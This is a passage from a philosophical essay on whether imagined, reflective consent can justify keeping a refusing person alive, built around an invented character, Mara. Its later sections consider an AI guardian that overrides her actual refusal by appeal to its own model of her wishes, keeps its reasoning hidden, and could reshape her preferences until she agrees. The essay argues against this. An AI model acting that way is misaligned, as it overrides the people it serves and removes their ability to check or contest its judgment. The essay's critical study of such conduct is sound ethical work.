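Cholbi thinks many interventions fail at least one of these. Risk factors such as depression, isolation and job loss are common, and most people who have them never attempt suicide. He cites a prominent researcher who concluded that experts predict future suicidal thoughts about as well as a coin flip. He also cites a meta-analysis of more than 1,100 randomized trials, which found that the most widely used treatments do not significantly reduce suicide attempts or deaths, and he adds that treatment tends to work better when the patient cooperates. As for the person's life as a whole, involuntary hospitalization can leave her with trauma, stigma, fewer friends and worse job prospects,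 some of which make suicidal thoughts more likely. Cholbi concludes that clinicians should second-guess their paternalistic instincts and prefer measures the person consents to.

His argument is most convincing about long or harsh measures for people who have only shown warning signs, and less convincing about someone in immediate danger. A bystander who finds an attempt under way does not need to predict it, and sitting with a person for a few hours is unlikely to damage the rest of her life. Poor prediction also matters less when the response is mild. If a friend asks ten people whether they are all right and only one is in danger, the nine unnecessary conversations do little harm.

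Mara's guardian easily meets the condition about prediction, because she has told him what she will do. He may also have an effective measure, since the medicine works and he can confine her. But nothing in the evidence suggests that force works better than inviting her to try a new city or a new treatment, and he would still have to show that her life as a whole will go better. Centuries of confinement could do more damage than a five-day stay in hospital, and she would have longer to suffer from it. Even if he met all three of Cholbi's conditions, he would have shown only that keeping her alive benefits her, not that she would agree to it.

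### From people in crisis to Mara

The studies of survivors strongly support the claim that many suicidal crises pass and that most people who live through one do not later die by suicide. Someone who meets a person in crisis therefore has good reason to expect that time and help could change that person's mind, but the studies are much less useful to Mara's guardian.

Suppose the guardian tells her that 52% of patients in Gardner's study who denied needing hospital later said they had needed it. If he knew nothing else about her, he might give her a similar chance of changing her mind. But the rate was 72% among those patients who did not feel coerced and 44% among those who did. Nobody has surveyed healthy people of 150 who have wanted to die for a decade, so he cannot tell which figure, if any, applies to her.

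How long she has held her wish also matters. Most coughs clear up within a few weeks, but that is a poor reason to expect a ten-year cough to clear up soon, because it has already outlasted those coughs. Likewise, if most suicidal crises end within hours or months, a wish that has survived ten years of reconsideration is probably not one of them. It might still change, since people sometimes abandon convictions they have held for decades, but the guardian cannot use statistics about short crises as evidence that it will.

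He also has better evidence than any survey, because he has been testing the thank-you theory on Mara herself. He has kept her alive against her will, and she has had time to approve of it but so far has not. If later approval can justify an intervention or show what a person would have agreed to, her continuing disapproval should count against him in the same way. He may answer that ten years is too soon to judge, which is not absurd in a life as long as hers, but then he should be able to tell her how long would be enough.

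## Which idealized self decides, and could it choose death?

Mara's guardian cannot learn from studies of other people's gratitude what she would agree to on reflection, so he needs other support for premise 1. He might turn to theories of well-being according to which a person's good depends on what she would want if she knew everything relevant.

### Wanting with full information

In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) uses two examples to show that getting what we actually want may not benefit us, and that we may benefit from things we don't want. A woman badly wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. Someone else has no desire for pineapple but would love it if he tried it.

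Both examples are awkward for subjectivists, who hold that things are good for a person because she wants them. Many have responded with a full information account. They imagine the person knowing the facts about the world and what each life open to her would be like. What she would then prefer, at least for her own life, determines what is good for her as she actually is. Sobel traces the idea to Mill, who thought the best judge of two options was someone acquainted with both, and lists Henry Sidgwick, Richard Brandt, Rawls and Peter Railton among those who developed or endorsed it.

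The approach resembles how people ordinarily deliberate. Joe Carlsmith notes in *On the limits of idealized values* that we often ask what we would think if we understood a situation better or if some emotion were not blinding us.

These theories are about what is good for a person, not what she consents to. So even if a fully informed Mara would wish to live, that alone would not establish premise 1.

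### What she would want for Mara

In the simplest version of the theory, the test is what the informed person would want for herself. This gives odd results, because being informed changes what is useful to her. A lost tourist has a use for a map, but she wouldn't if she already knew every street in the city.

Railton therefore defined a person's good differently, as what he "would want himself to want, or to pursue" if he considered his present situation with full and vivid information and without errors of reasoning (quoted in Rosati 1995). On this definition the idealized self advises the actual one, and Rosati calls theories of this kind "Ideal Advisor" theories.

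The change matters a lot for Mara. Imagine an idealized Mara who knows what thousands of lives are like, hears patterns in music that the real Mara cannot hear, and finds each century more absorbing than the last. If the guardian asks what she wants for herself, she may well choose another thousand years. But if he asks what she wants for the real Mara, she has to consider what those years would be like for someone without her abilities. She might want the real Mara to live, to die, or to try something new for a year and then decide.

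On the simpler version, a long life could count as good for Mara because a woman with different abilities would enjoy it. Railton's version avoids this mistake, but the guardian also loses an easy argument. The more capacity for enjoyment he adds to the idealized Mara, the less he can infer about the real Mara from the idealized Mara's own wish to live.

An adviser's wish is also not consent. Mara's sister might know her well, love her and want her to live, and still have no power to consent to treatment on her behalf. The guardian will reply that the idealized Mara is Mara herself, but this is harder to defend once he describes what the idealized Mara would have to know.

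### Can one mind compare the lives?

Fifteen years before he defended the reasons for idealizing, Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that the full information approach is unworkable. To rank possible lives, the idealized self must know what each would be like. A written description may not be enough, because some things can be learned only through experience. *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of Sobel's argument by the online writer Gwern, describes two ways an idealized self might get that experience.

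The idealized self might live the lives one after another and remember them all, but then it would not experience the later lives as the actual person would. If Mara begins a new century remembering forty other versions of it, she will not experience her first friendship in that century as her first. The order could also affect the verdict. A quiet life on an island may seem peaceful after a war and dull after a century of travel. Even ten lives can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and it is hard to see which order would be neutral.

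Alternatively, the idealized self might forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. It would then experience each life as the person living it would, but it would still have to compare lives in which it had cared about different things. Suppose that in one life Mara is a nun who thinks worldly success is worthless, and in another she is an ambitious politician who thinks convents are a waste of talent. She could remember both convictions and still not know which to use in comparing the two lives.

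Krister Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (2007) gives an example in which the problem arises with only two options, because the person would endorse neither one after choosing it. She knows that if she marries, she will adopt such high standards for marriage that she will wish she were single. If she stays single, her standards will be lower and she will wish she were married.

If the guardian asks only Mara's possible future selves at 250 whether she should have gone on living, he will hear only from those who did, because if she dies there will be no later Mara to ask.

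*Against utilitarianism* reports two replies to Sobel. Stephen Campbell suggests that the idealized self could compare lives two at a time and produce a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise, much as people already choose between careers. Anton Tupa holds that someone can assess a life flawlessly without adopting the point of view of the person living it. In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a related point. If he became addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was an excellent idea, but he does not want that future enthusiasm to count as a reason to give him heroin now. He would rather judge the future experience by his present values.

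Yudkowsky's reply seems right about heroin, and it makes comparing lives more manageable. But it doesn't help Mara's guardian. If we judge the next century by her present values, he can't settle the matter by predicting that she would come to love it once she was living it. He has to show that she would choose it by the values she has today, which she has been applying for ten years.

Loeb (1995) raised a more practical difficulty, that learning enough to compare the options would take lifetimes. People in Mara's world can live that long, but Mara would have to live through the centuries she refuses. Gwern replies that limits like this apply to human beings and not to a sufficiently powerful idealized mind. That may be true, but making the mind more powerful also makes it less like Mara's.

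### Does the idealized self speak for her?

According to Murphy (1999), Rosati objects that the information needed to assess possible lives would change a person so much that her new desires would lack authority over the person she was. Murphy compares this to Dworkin's doubt about whether the decisions of imaginary contractors can bind real people. Sobel similarly argued that a full information account removes limits that help shape how we value anything.

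Mara, for example, cares about her translation partly because it is difficult and because she can read the poems in a language her friends cannot. A mind that had lived as a native speaker of every language might see little point in translating anything. If it advised her to drop the project, its advice would accurately reflect its own values but not necessarily hers.

Learning does not always have this effect. Mara knows far more at 150 than she did at 40, and she has not become a stranger with no right to speak for herself. A defender of idealization can say that extra knowledge only continues a process everyone goes through. But Mara acquired her present outlook by living, and she now uses it to make her own decisions. Nobody thinks that at 40 she was bound by the views she would hold at 150.

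Gwern quotes Murphy's suggestion that a theory that requires less information might escape these criticisms. It probably would, but modest reflection leaves premise 1 doubtful, since Mara has already reflected in this way for ten years.

### Better off dead?

Near the end of his 1994 article, Sobel also suggested that an idealized self might be so used to a richer existence that it would judge its ordinary counterpart better off dead, but his case does not rest on this possibility. Gwern omits it from his reconstruction as one of the weaker arguments, objecting that it attributes human moods to the idealized mind.

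One commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* thinks that, instead of death, an idealized self in this position would advise raising the ordinary person to its own level, which must be possible if anyone has created the idealized self. Yudkowsky suspects that the imagined contempt for ordinary life comes from people's tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, typically two to two and a half times as strongly. To a mind with this tendency, an ordinary life looks like a terrible loss. Because the tendency also makes people's choices inconsistent, he thinks a careful idealization would remove it, leaving a mind that saw improvements in the person's life as gains.

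Husak's example of young adults who misjudge life with a severe disability is another reason to distrust such a verdict, because the idealized self would also be judging a condition worse than its own. But if the guardian argues that this gap makes the idealized self unreliable when it recommends death for Mara, he must accept that it is just as unreliable when it recommends life.

If he took the advice to raise Mara to a higher level, he would be altering her mind so that she could enjoy the next century. That is a further intervention, and she has not agreed to it either.

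Sobel's suggestion is a problem for the guardian even if it is unlikely to be true. Full information accounts define a person's good as whatever her idealized self would want for her, and nothing in that definition guarantees that this self would want her to live. If the guardian adds that guarantee, he is no longer finding out what Mara would choose.

### Three ways of reflecting

Suppose someone could discover with certainty what Mara would decide after each of three kinds of reflection.

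| Procedure | Fault it corrects | What she would decide |
|---|---|---|
| **Discussion.** Mara spends a year away from her guardian, with every fact she asks for, talking to friends who disagree with her. | Haste and isolation | To die now |
| **Sampling.** She vividly experiences parts of fifty possible next centuries and remembers them all. In the eleventh she becomes a composer. | Ignorance of what the future would feel like | To live on with no end date |
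| **Advice.** A Mara who remembers whole lives of many kinds considers what she wants for the actual Mara. | Mistaking an idealized person's tastes for the real person's | To finish her translation, which will take twenty years, and then die |

All three procedures are reasonable, because each corrects a fault that can spoil a real decision and none assumes that life or death is the right answer. But premise 1 is false if reflection means discussion, and may be true if it means sampling. If it means advice, the guardian could have her agreement for at most twenty years, and only if the adviser also wanted him to use force.

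He could let the three versions of Mara vote. If they vote on each plan separately, all three plans lose two to one. If they compare the plans in pairs, the twenty-year plan could beat both others, since the Mara who wants to die now may prefer twenty years to an endless life, and the Mara who wants to live may prefer twenty years to none. This would give the guardian some support for choosing a limited time. But if the vote also included the versions of Mara that would result from a two-year and a three-year discussion, and both agreed with the one-year version, dying now would win three to two. The outcome depends on which versions get a vote, and they cannot settle that by voting.

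A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* sees no problem with such disagreement. "Bald" has borderline cases, and a theory of well-being may have them too. If some informed selves recommend one life and others recommend another, perhaps neither life is better for the person. This is a sensible view of well-being, but it is not enough to justify overriding a refusal. If there is no fact about what Mara would decide on reflection, it is not true that she would agree.

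The guardian could show good faith by choosing a procedure before he knew the result and promising to accept it, even if it was death. He would still have to explain why he should be the one to choose the procedure. He could avoid that problem by asking Mara to choose it and to say whether she would accept the result. If she said yes, he would have her actual consent and would not need to rely on hypothetical consent.

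### Enoch's test

In his 2005 article *Why Idealize?*, Enoch asks what entitles anyone to replace a person's actual attitudes with idealized ones. Sobel recounts Enoch's example of a man who wants to know the time. It makes sense for him to check that his watch battery is charged, because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be correct, and he would not have this reason to check the battery.

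Subjectivists hold that our attitudes make things good for us, so they cannot say that they idealize those attitudes to get closer to an independent truth. Enoch also thinks they can't justify idealizing just by saying that it gives more believable results, since people can construct many different theories that do so. He is more lenient towards theorists who openly propose to revise the ordinary idea of value.

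Enoch later applied this reasoning to consent. An idealization is legitimate only if some reason for it fits the reason for caring about actual attitudes. Suppose a philosopher thinks that being red is just looking red, then finds that white things look red under coloured light. She may restrict her theory to normal observers in good light if that is compatible with her reasons for linking colour to appearance. If her theory was meant only to respect how things look to actual people, she ought to give it up instead.

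Sobel answers that subjectivists do have a suitable reason. They want the desires that count to be based on an accurate idea of what the person is choosing. He imagines a careful test of which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. The testers might cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order. They do this so that she can learn what each flavour is like, without assuming that she ought to prefer a particular one.

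This is a good defence of some idealizations, and it also suggests where they should stop. Telling Mara what medicine can offer in the next century is like cleaning her palate, which helps to reveal her own taste. Asking a mind that delights in what bores her is more like giving her a different tongue, which would reveal someone else's taste. The philosopher Dale Dorsey has argued that critics and defenders of idealization both overlook how different its roles can be, and the difference between these two matters to Mara.

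Under Enoch's test, the guardian has to ask why Mara's actual attitudes mattered. One reason was that she should live by her own deep commitments. An idealization can serve that purpose if it corrects her factual mistakes but keeps those commitments. The other reason was that she should have the last say, and no idealized decision can serve that purpose once she has made a real one. So only this modest idealization passes the test, and only in part. As far as anyone can tell, Mara would still refuse if she were idealized in that way.

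The watch example also forces the guardian to say what he thinks reflection is for. If he believes that living is right for Mara whatever she would decide, and that reflection would only help her see this, he should defend the value of her life directly. If he believes that her reflective decision would make living right, he has to accept that a reflective decision to die would make dying right.

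### The parity test

Tomas, an invented man, lives in the same world as Mara. He is also 150, healthy and well informed, and for ten years he has consistently said that he wants to go on living. Suppose his guardian somehow knows that if Tomas reflected fully, he would change his mind and agree to let the guardian end his life. The guardian could then argue as follows.

1. After reflection, Tomas would agree to his guardian's ending his life.
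2. That imagined agreement has the permissive force of consent.
3. Its force outweighs his actual refusal.
4. The guardian knows that premise 1 is true.

Therefore the guardian may kill Tomas.

Hardly anyone would accept this conclusion. Tomas has said no, and it would be monstrous to kill him because a more reflective version of him would have said yes. But the argument has the same form as the one about Mara. The parity test is to swap life and death in an argument from imagined agreement and see whether it still seems acceptable. Anyone who accepts the argument about Mara but rejects the one about Tomas has to name a difference between them. If that difference has nothing to do with consent, the argument about Mara depended on something other than consent.

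When people cannot speak for themselves, imagined choices are already used to justify both giving treatment and withdrawing it. Dworkin's doctor could give blood to an unconscious man because he would have accepted it, and the *Quinlan* court let Karen's family and doctors withdraw her respirator if she would have refused it. So nothing in the idea of an imagined choice limits it to keeping people alive. Tomas is protected because he, like Mara, is awake and has refused.

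The test does not undermine the case for emergency suicide prevention, which depends on real doubt about whether the person's choice is voluntary, not on hypothetical consent.

### Is the difference that death is final?

Killing Tomas cannot be undone, whereas Mara's guardian can always change his mind. This difference is a strong reason to demand better evidence before acting on a prediction that someone would agree to die. But the example stipulates that the guardian knows what Tomas would agree to, so there is no mistake about it to correct. Killing Tomas still seems wrong, so the danger of error cannot be the whole explanation. Mara's loss is also permanent in one respect, since nobody can give her back a century she lived against her will.

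Life is valuable and death is usually a great loss, so the guardian might appeal to welfare instead. That argument could help to justify protecting people, but it would not fully explain Tomas's case. Suppose his next century will be so unhappy that death would be better for him, and he knows this and still wants to live. His guardian may not kill him even then, so the value of his future cannot be what makes his refusal decisive.

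Another possible difference is that killing is worse than confining someone or treating her by force, and the guardian could point to a special duty not to kill. To see how much depends on that duty, suppose Tomas stays alive by taking a daily pill that he owns, and his guardian hides the pills. Some philosophers would call this killing and others would not, but either way it seems plainly wrong. If a duty not to kill does explain the difference, the guardian owes it to Tomas regardless of what a reflective Tomas would agree to.

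The guardian has a better reply that does concern consent. In many legal systems, consent cannot make killing lawful. If even Tomas's actual agreement would be void, his imagined agreement could hardly count. But Dutch law, for instance, allows a doctor to end a patient's life at her own voluntary and well-considered request, under strict conditions. Under such a law, a competent patient's actual request can change what her doctor may do, but an imagined request changes nothing if she says she wants to live. So the reply explains why Tomas is safe in some countries, but not why he should be safe in all of them.

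Finally, the guardian might claim that reflective people would agree to a rule under which others would keep them alive on the strength of a good prediction, but never kill them on the strength of one. Many people probably would choose a rule like this, because they fear being killed by mistake more than being kept alive by mistake. This argument relies on imagined consent to a policy, like Gerald Dworkin's argument from insurance, and it too supports a delay rather than centuries of detention. A guardian who relies on such a rule is also no longer claiming that Mara herself would agree.

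### Berlin's "real self"

Isaiah Berlin described the political danger of arguments like the guardian's in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, his 1958 inaugural lecture at Oxford. He distinguished negative freedom, the absence of interference by others, from positive freedom, being one's own master. He traced the steps by which rulers had made the idea of self-mastery dangerous, though it can seem harmless.

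People who speak of mastering themselves often imagine two selves, one rational and one driven by impulse, and may come to think of the rational self as the real one. Rulers, parties or churches can then claim to know what a person's real self wants better than she does. They can force her to do it and tell her that she is not being coerced, because she is only doing what she truly wills. They can also dismiss her protests as coming from her lower self.

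Berlin called this a "monstrous impersonation", a phrase Pope later took as the title of his article on hard paternalism. The mistake is to treat what a person would choose if she were something she is not as what she actually chooses. Berlin allowed that it could sometimes be justifiable to coerce people into serving a goal, such as public health, that they would pursue themselves if they were more enlightened. He objected to the further claim that they have therefore willed the coercion and remain free.

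Mara's guardian makes something close to this further claim. If he said he was overriding her decision because he valued her life, she could dispute his reasons and ask others to judge between them. But he tells her that she would agree with him if she reflected enough, so he can treat any objection she makes as further evidence that she hasn't.

Berlin's warning leaves open whether people's actual choices should always be taken at face value. In *False Consciousness for Liberals*, Enoch points out that people form their preferences in particular circumstances, often with few options. A person who hands her wallet to a robber has not given it away, and oppressed people sometimes consent to their own oppression. Enoch argues that when injustice has shaped a person's preferences, a choice based on them is less autonomous. He draws only tentative political conclusions, partly because it still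 matters that she has the last say.

This could apply to Mara. If her society despises the very old and gives them nothing to do, injustice may have helped cause her wish to die. Her guardian would then have a good reason to doubt that the wish fully expresses her own commitments. But the doubt would come from something that actually happened to her, which other people could investigate without asking what an idealized Mara would say. The obvious remedy would be to give her the respect and opportunities she had lacked, and then ask her again.

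## An AI that claims to know what a person would choose

Premise 4 of the guardian's argument is that he knows what Mara would agree to after reflection. She tells him the opposite, and studies of other people are a poor guide to her, so he might turn to an AI system. The system could read everything she has written, build a model of how she thinks, and predict what she would decide after more thought. Or the guardian could be an AI, with a model of Mara that nobody else can inspect.

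Nobody has shown that a system can do this, but researchers have measured how well people and computers predict other people's medical choices.

### Relatives as predictors

A surrogate, usually a relative, makes substituted judgments for a patient. To test surrogates, researchers describe an imaginary illness to someone who can still answer, ask which treatments she would want, and separately ask her surrogate to guess her answers. In one scenario, a stroke has left the patient in a coma and on a breathing machine, and doctors must know whether to try to revive her if her heart stops. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) summarise their 2006 review of 16 such studies. Across 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the surrogates guessed correctly about 68% of the time.

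Surrogates whom the patients had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin. Discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy in these studies either, though the evidence on this is mixed. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which surrogates who had talked to the patient about her preferences were considerably more accurate.

An overall accuracy score can also hide the errors that matter most. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports a study of 200 pairs who imagined that the patient had had a stroke. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, surrogates were right 96% of the time. But only five patients would have refused the drug, and the surrogates identified just one of them. Guessing that every patient wanted the drug would have been right 97.5% of the time, despite missing all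 five refusals.

### Predictors built from data

Shalowitz and colleagues also tested a simple rule that uses no information about the individual. It predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if she has at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and that otherwise she will not. In the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. (Both figures are higher than 68% probably because these scenarios were easier.)

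Ethicists later proposed a more detailed "patient preference predictor", which would use surveys to find out what people of the patient's age, sex, religion and so on tend to want. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes the first version to use machine learning. Its developers used data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want doctors to attempt resuscitation if their heart stopped. They trained one model on demographic facts, another on the kind of data found in health records, and a third on richer information about personal preferences. All three predicted the participants' choices better than their partners did, with an accuracy of up to 70.6%.

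Critics object that a prediction based on what similar people want does not respect the patient's own reasons. In response, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed, in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, a language model trained further on the individual patient's data, which might include her emails, health records and answers to interviews. They had not finished and formally tested a detailed prototype by April 2026, when they replied to their critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. They want the model to inform decisions about patients who have lost capacity, mostly alongside human surrogates. They do not propose using it to overrule a patient who can speak.

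### Language models as stand-ins

*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) describes a small study that tested a language model as a personal proxy for life-and-death decisions. Fifteen people aged 40 and over trained a system that ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, by telling it what they valued and how much pain or expense they would accept for a longer life. They then considered five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to having only weeks to live. In each, they decided whether they would want resuscitation, then saw the system's recommendation and its stated reasons, and said whether they agreed with the recommendation.

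Participants agreed with the system's recommendation in 65 of 75 cases, or 86.7%. But the recommendation matched the choice they had already made in only 56 cases, about 75%. In the other nine cases where they agreed, the participant had first chosen the opposite. Perhaps the system's reasons reminded them of something they cared about, or perhaps they deferred to a confident explanation. In either case, the higher figure reflects the system's influence as well as its ability to predict.

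A much larger study, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), found that detailed personal data helped surprisingly little. The researchers created "digital twins" of real people by giving a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions. They then compared people with their twins in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a news article. They scored accuracy by how close the two answers were, so if a person chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin chose 6, the twin scored 0.833.

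| What the model knew about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| Demographic facts only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| (Random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |

The correlation measures how well the twins captured differences between people, and 0.20 is weak. Earlier tests sounded more promising. In one, researchers built twins from two-hour interviews and reported 85% accuracy. But this was relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers, so it doesn't mean the twins got 85% of answers right. Peng and colleagues also note that the earlier tests used well-known surveys and experiments, which may have been in the language models' training data.

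They found that the twins also tended to be more rational than the people they modelled. This could easily mislead Mara's guardian. If her twin's answers were more coolly reasoned than her own, he might think they showed what she would choose after reflection, when the twin was only an inaccurate copy.

### Predicting a change of mind

Newer models may do better on all these tests. But the tests compare a prediction with an answer that someone has actually given, whereas the guardian needs to know what Mara would say after reflection she has not done.

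Deliberative polls come closest to testing that. Organisers ask a representative group of citizens for their opinions, give them information and time for discussion, and then ask again. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the result shows what the public would think if it were better informed, not what it thinks now. *DeliberationBench* (2026) notes that the average opinion often changes substantially, so a prediction that ignored the effect of deliberation would often be wrong.

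*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tests whether language models can reproduce such changes. In 2017 a South Korean panel considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Its members gave their views at the start, after studying the arguments, and after a three-day meeting. The researchers built AI agents from the records of real respondents and had them debate in 83 groups of six. The agents reproduced neither the panel's starting opinions nor the way those opinions later changed. Debate did not consistently bring the agents closer to the real panel than having each one reason alone.

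If a model cannot yet predict the effect of a three-day meeting about reactors, the guardian has little reason to trust its prediction of what Mara would conclude about her life after far more reflection. People's views about the end of life can also be hard to predict. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which roughly 30% of patients changed their preferences in unexpected ways. This is evidence that Mara might change her mind, but it doesn't show that the guardian knows she would.

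### A thousand refusals

Suppose that of 1,000 people who refuse to be kept alive, 800 would change their minds on reflection and 200 would not. Suppose also that prediction has improved so much that an AI system correctly classifies 95% of the people in each group. The system overrides the refusal of everyone it predicts would change their mind.

| | Would change their minds | Would not | Total |
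|---|---|---|---|
| System overrides the refusal | 760 | 10 | 770 |
| System respects the refusal | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Almost 99% of the people the system overrides would have changed their minds, and if it had respected every refusal, 800 people would have died who would have chosen life after more thought. But it also keeps ten steadfast people alive against their will, perhaps for centuries. The ten will tell the system it is wrong about them, but many of the other 760 may say the same, and since it misclassified the ten, it has no way to tell them from the others.

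The result also depends on the assumption that four in five would change their minds. That might be reasonable for people in a crisis, but Mara has held to her decision for ten years. Suppose only 20 of 1,000 people like her would change their minds. The same system, still 95% accurate in each group, would override 19 of these 20 and 49 of the other 980. It would now be wrong about 49 of the 68 people it overrides, or 72%. So even if the guardian could prove his system was 95% accurate, he would still need to know how often people like Mara change their minds.

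The table also favors the system by counting all 760 people as successes. Some of them might choose to live but still object, as Dax Cowart did, to being forced. If a quarter of them would share his view, the system overrides another 190 people without even their imagined consent.

None of this is a reason to hesitate in an emergency, when a rescuer does not need such a prediction.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

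*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) is the best-known proposal for an AI that acts on what people would want after reflection. Yudkowsky was asking what goal to give a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.

He begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside it. It is really in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but Yudkowsky says that his "volition" is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. To work out someone's volition in harder cases, an AI would have to extrapolate from what the person is like now, and Yudkowsky identifies three things that can make this difficult:

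- **Spread** is unpredictability. Fred might go on to want any of several things.
- **Muddle** is inconsistency. Fred might be unhappy if he got a banana and equally unhappy if he did not.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as he is now. At a short distance, Fred would readily agree once he had heard the explanation. At a medium distance he would need a long education first, and at a long distance he would find his own volition incomprehensible.

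Coherent extrapolated volition is what humankind would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. An AI guided by it would act on wishes that many people's extrapolated selves strongly shared. Where the AI could not predict what people would want, it would leave the options open. Yudkowsky meant this plan only as a starting point, since the AI's first task would be to find out what people would want to replace the plan with.

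His view of overriding someone's present wishes depends on who does it. He allows humans only short-distance extrapolation of each other's wishes. If Fred says that he has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of running other people's lives for their own good. By this standard, a human guardian could not justify overriding Mara's wishes, since she has heard his arguments for ten years.

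Yudkowsky does not apply the same rule to a superintelligence. He imagines giving Fred a genie that warns him his wish is dangerous and, when he angrily tells it to obey, grants the wish and kills him. Yudkowsky thinks that giving Fred this genie would be little better than shooting him. In coherent extrapolated volition, a person's present decision counts for something, but it can lose to the horror that his future self would predictably feel. He also suggests that a distant future self should have much more power to stop something than to push people towards a goal they cannot understand. (By the end of the essay he no longer thinks this rule has to be part of the starting point.)

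An AI guardian could describe its treatment of Mara as a veto of this kind, which stops her from doing one thing she would regret. Mara could answer that it is pushing her towards a centuries-long future that she has rejected. Both descriptions are accurate, so the distinction between stopping and pushing does not resolve their disagreement.

Yudkowsky's proposal also doesn't match premise 1. He chose to extrapolate the wishes of humankind as a whole because he thought a system that started with everyone could later decide to follow each individual's wishes, while one that started with individuals could not later switch to the wishes of the whole. So the AI might keep Mara alive because most extrapolated people would favour a rule that required it, even if an extrapolated Mara would not. This is closer to Gerald Dworkin's argument from insurance than to a claim about what Mara herself would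 agree to.

When a correspondent worried that the AI could coerce individuals, Yudkowsky conceded that it could. He thought that if he wrote a list of inalienable rights into it, he would be taking over the world himself, and would get some of the rights wrong. He suggested a safeguard called a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could refuse to let the AI go ahead. He also denied that coherent extrapolated volition would have any moral authority, and said he would not be obliged to change his opinions if it differed from them. An AI guardian that treats its model of Mara as having authority over her therefore claims more for that model than Yudkowsky claimed for coherent extrapolated volition.

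### When only the AI holds the model

Yudkowsky's safeguard works only if somebody can judge the AI's predictions. Earp and colleagues explain why this is difficult even for their more modest tool. An unconscious patient cannot confirm a prediction, and if she recovers, the illness may have changed her views. They propose testing the tool by comparing its predictions with the answers of people who can still give them.

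If we apply that test to Mara, the model fails, because it predicts that she would agree and she refuses. The AI can reply, as a human guardian would, that she has not reflected enough, but then none of her answers could count against its prediction.

An independent body could run a fairer test by finding volunteers willing to spend a year discussing a hard decision, having the AI submit sealed predictions, and opening them when the year was over. A good record would be evidence about what a year of discussion does to people, but not about what Mara would choose after living through a thousand possible lives, since no volunteer could do that. If the AI were a superintelligence, the people checking its work might also have to rely on it to judge whether they had checked properly.

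Yudkowsky's rule was not to trust anything until you have seen that it works better than you do. Yet he guessed that his AI should not show its reasoning, because people should develop their own philosophy instead of asking for the answer. That may be good for humanity's moral growth, but if Mara's guardian followed this advice, Mara could not look for mistakes in the reasoning that keeps her alive.

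The AI's makers also have to decide what counts as reflection. Yudkowsky accepts that programmers must choose the starting point and that different choices might lead to different results. Even simple tools raise this problem. A post on a BMJ blog describes a team that set out to predict patients' resuscitation status and first had to decide whether that meant the status a patient had, the one she would have wanted, or the one that she and her doctor would probably have agreed on after discussing it. Whoever picks the procedure may in effect pick the answer, since for Mara discussion led to death now, sampling led to an endless life, and advice led to twenty more years.

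This is especially worrying if a private company owns the model. A company that sells the treatment that halts aging earns money for every year Mara lives. It would not have to falsify anything, since it could choose sampling over discussion and call the choice technical. A company that had to pay for her care would have the opposite incentive. Some surrogates interviewed for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* feared that others might use predictors to deny patients expensive care. If the company kept the model secret, Mara could not take her data elsewhere for a second opinion.

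The AI could also change Mara until its prediction came true. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which is about how AI systems affect people's preferences, gives a definition that shows the danger. It measures "reflective endorsement" as

J(τ) = D(τ; θ_T)

where τ is the course of events, θ_T is the person's preferences at a final time T, and D is how far she endorses those events by those preferences. This is a sensible way to allow for the fact that people change. But if the AI can influence her preferences, it can raise the score in two ways. It can make τ something that she would endorse anyway, or it can alter θ_T until she endorses whatever it did. It might also choose the time T at which she happens to be most content. An AI guardian that used only this test could pass it by the kind of forced conversion that Rawls ruled out.

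In the study by Sim and colleagues, the system recommended the opposite of a participant's choice 19 times, and in nine of those cases the participant changed their mind after reading its reasons. The system had only a few paragraphs to persuade them. A superintelligence could spend decades with Mara and control what she read and whom she met. If she eventually agreed, nobody could tell whether it had predicted her agreement or caused it.

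Finally, Mara might have nowhere to go. Ms B could take her hospital to court, and a patient who distrusts her doctor can look for another. Human guardians also make mistakes, fall asleep and die. But a superintelligence might run the hospitals, advise the courts and watch the borders. Yudkowsky mentions the story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots protect people from harm without regard for their liberty. If the ten steadfast people in the invented example can't leave, the system's mistake lasts as long as the system does. And if everyone is subject to the same model, an error about one person may be repeated for everyone like her.

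### If the model were perfect

These objections apply to imperfect or dishonest systems. A defender of the guardian can reply by imagining an AI that is never wrong about what people would choose, does not try to influence anyone, and has makers with no interest in the result.

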